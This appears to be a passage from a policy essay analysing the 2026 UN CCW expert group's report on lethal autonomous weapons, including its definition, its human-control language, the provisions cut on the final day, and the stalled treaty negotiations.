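Under the December draft, states were also not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September 2026, the day before the final session ended, in den Bosch removed that paragraph. According to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while a softer word might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

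This paragraph bears on the Dutch claim about what a state would want to *develop or commission*. If no state wants to build a weapon it cannot lawfully control, no state gives up anything it wants by promising not to build one, yet the group could not agree on that promise.

That doesn't show that anyone plans to build such a weapon. The paragraph covered everything that cannot comply with the law, so a government may have feared that others would use it to challenge ordinary research. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development, and India said the following week that no future framework should impede them. Still, a state that now intends only to keep its options open may later decide to build one.

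### Capability, not purpose

Officially, the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. But In den Bosch had recommended stopping the clock that evening, and AFP dated the agreement to Saturday in a story The Express Tribune carried as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the characterisation of LAWS. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole description. A weapon's main function and its designers' intentions make no difference to whether it fits. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but did not adopt them.

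A definition based on what a weapon can do covers weapons that one based on intended use can miss. The American directive, for example, classes some weapons as semi-autonomous according to their intended use. Under paragraph 25, as the chair explained it, the Harop is a LAWS even when an operator supervises it, because it *can* do the whole job by itself.

Capability is harder to judge in software than in hardware. If an overnight update would let a drone with target lock search for its own targets, an inspector examining it the day before has to decide whether it already counts as "capable".

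In den Bosch also explained that people have chosen the target if the personnel planning an attack have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. If they have named only a class of objects, and the weapon decides which of them to attack, the weapon falls within the characterisation. A munition sent against six tanks that a scout has just seen could therefore fall outside it, while one sent to find any tank in the valley falls inside, as does the Harpy.

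### Control, directly or indirectly

The September text still required control and human judgement. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Italy said people exercise both "directly or indirectly" (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The word "indirectly" matters for a weapon that nobody can recall because it allows the Dutch view that limits set before launch count as control. PAX had called that view a loophole.

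Just before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey took the word "must" in the text to express obligations that each state already had.

A statement by one delegation doesn't bind the others. But Turkey joined the consensus on this understanding and asked for the statement to be recorded, so it can hold to that reading later. The text is also non-binding, so states can tolerate a disagreement about its meaning more easily, though they will find it harder to resolve.

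### The last day's cuts

The prohibitions survived, at least in outline. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gave special weight to paragraph 32 of the July draft, which prohibited using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Turkey still listed that paragraph among the "must" provisions on the final evening. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

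Human Rights Watch also reported that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law alone. This leaves out human rights law, which would apply if a government used obedient drones to kill its own people outside any war.

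American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The diplomats also removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. By then the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left at the organisers' request.

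Removing the predictability requirement especially weakens paragraph 32. The ICRC had argued in August that the paragraph worked together with the requirement that a weapon's functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Commanders must still be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but the text no longer specifies how the weapon must be designed to make that possible.

The Pentagon requires its own engineers to look for unanticipated behaviour, and in den Bosch said that some delegations objected to these terms because humanitarian law has no agreed meaning for them. The objections therefore don't show that Washington and Moscow want unpredictable weapons. A government can require its own weapons to be reliable and still refuse to let rivals judge whether they are. But this refusal makes the Dutch claim less reassuring. If every state wants control for selfish reasons,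 promising it should be easy, yet two of the largest military powers would not do so in these words.

It is less clear what happened to the deactivation measure. Neither In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text for the preparatory meeting nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions it.

France told the same meeting that some elements were missing and needed more work, including limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. On the final evening, Turkey had still been interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters to make sure it allowed a machine to navigate and protect itself. The group therefore probably weakened or dropped the safeguard within hours of adoption. Turkey's concern suggests an innocent reason: a drone that changes course to avoid a missile has changed its plan without human approval, and it is hard to write a rule that allows this but forbids a machine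 to choose a new purpose.

### The same munition under each rule

| Rule | Does it cover a Harpy-like munition? | Does it ban the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| China, if a weapon needs all five characteristics | No | No |
| China's 2022 standard for acceptable weapons, if states made it compulsory | Yes | Yes, because nobody can suspend it |
| France and Germany, 2022 | Yes, in the regulated tier | No |
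| GGE draft, December 2025 | Yes | No, but it bans uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Yes | No, though the same limit on use appears to remain, with less guidance |
| The ICRC's additions, August 2026 | Yes | No, as long as it attacks only military radars |

The ICRC's additions are stricter than they look in the table. They would ban LAWS that people trigger by their presence, and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A drone that hunts vans on a supply road would break the second rule. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

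### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Turkish outlet Anews quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states supported the call. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 for the 2025 vote. The committee votes by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution doesn't oblige any state to negotiate.

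The states that could block an agreement were at the September meeting in Geneva. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It thought LAWS could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions because questions such as how to review modified weapons remained open. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. But Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the outstanding issues, and Panama suggested that five days a year would be enough if the group was going to repeat itself.

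The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November, ended without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m., according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

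The delegates settled on a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

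More states resisted than the three named in the Reuters account. According to RBC-Ukraine, a news outlet that summarised a Guardian report, diplomats said Russia had dragged out the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. In the same account, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text, and some delegates thought existing law was enough. China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one.

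France's position may be compatible with its statement in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, since an instrument need not be binding. China's openness is less surprising given how narrowly it defined the forbidden weapon in 2018, because a state using that definition can accept a binding ban and lose nothing.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines. They could write stricter rules, but the states that resisted in Geneva would probably not take part. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

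### What the ban on blinding lasers shows

Defenders of early bans usually point to the CCW's fourth protocol. States adopted it in October 1995, before any army had made blinding lasers a regular weapon, and it came into force in 1998. It forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not producing them. It also exempts blindness that results incidentally from a lawful use of lasers, for example against an enemy's optical equipment.

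The protocol came early, but China and the United States both had something to give up. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes. The US Army was developing lasers that could blind, and it cancelled one of them, the Laser Countermeasure System, that October. The precedent is therefore evidence that states will renounce a weapon within their reach if they find it repugnant and can manage without it. It is much weaker evidence about a ban on a weapon that nobody is developing.

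States also found blinding lasers easy to do without, because they could keep their laser rangefinders and target designators. The protocol allowed this by banning only lasers designed to blind. The GGE rejected a test based on design for autonomous weapons, with good reason, since some munitions can attack with or without an operator. But a test based on capability covers many weapons that armies rely on, so states will resist strict prohibitions based on it.

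The better argument for banning a weapon that nobody wants yet is that a ban will never be easier to agree on. No army has trained crews on a machine that sets its own objectives, no company depends on selling one, and no general would have to explain what will replace it. A ban that changes nothing when states sign it can still matter twenty years later. If armed forces approach such a machine by small steps, as jamming and speed encourage them to do, a military lawyer or an engineer can cite the ban when somebody proposes the last step.

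That argument works only if people can recognise the last step from the ban's description when they reach it. China's definition fails this test because it requires all five characteristics, so a weapon with the other four could avoid the ban by discriminating even slightly between targets. "Completely outside human control" is not much better, since an officer will always have switched the weapon on. The December safeguard against a system that changes its own mission parameters was more useful, because engineers can test whether a system does this.

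An empty ban can also do harm if governments treat it as the whole answer, because it does not restrict the munitions they have already stockpiled. The ban is still worth having alongside rules for existing weapons, but it is a poor substitute for them. The September report offers little of a ban or of such rules. Its most useful part may be paragraph 25, which describes an autonomous weapon, because the new group can attach stricter duties to that description without first spending another decade on a definition.
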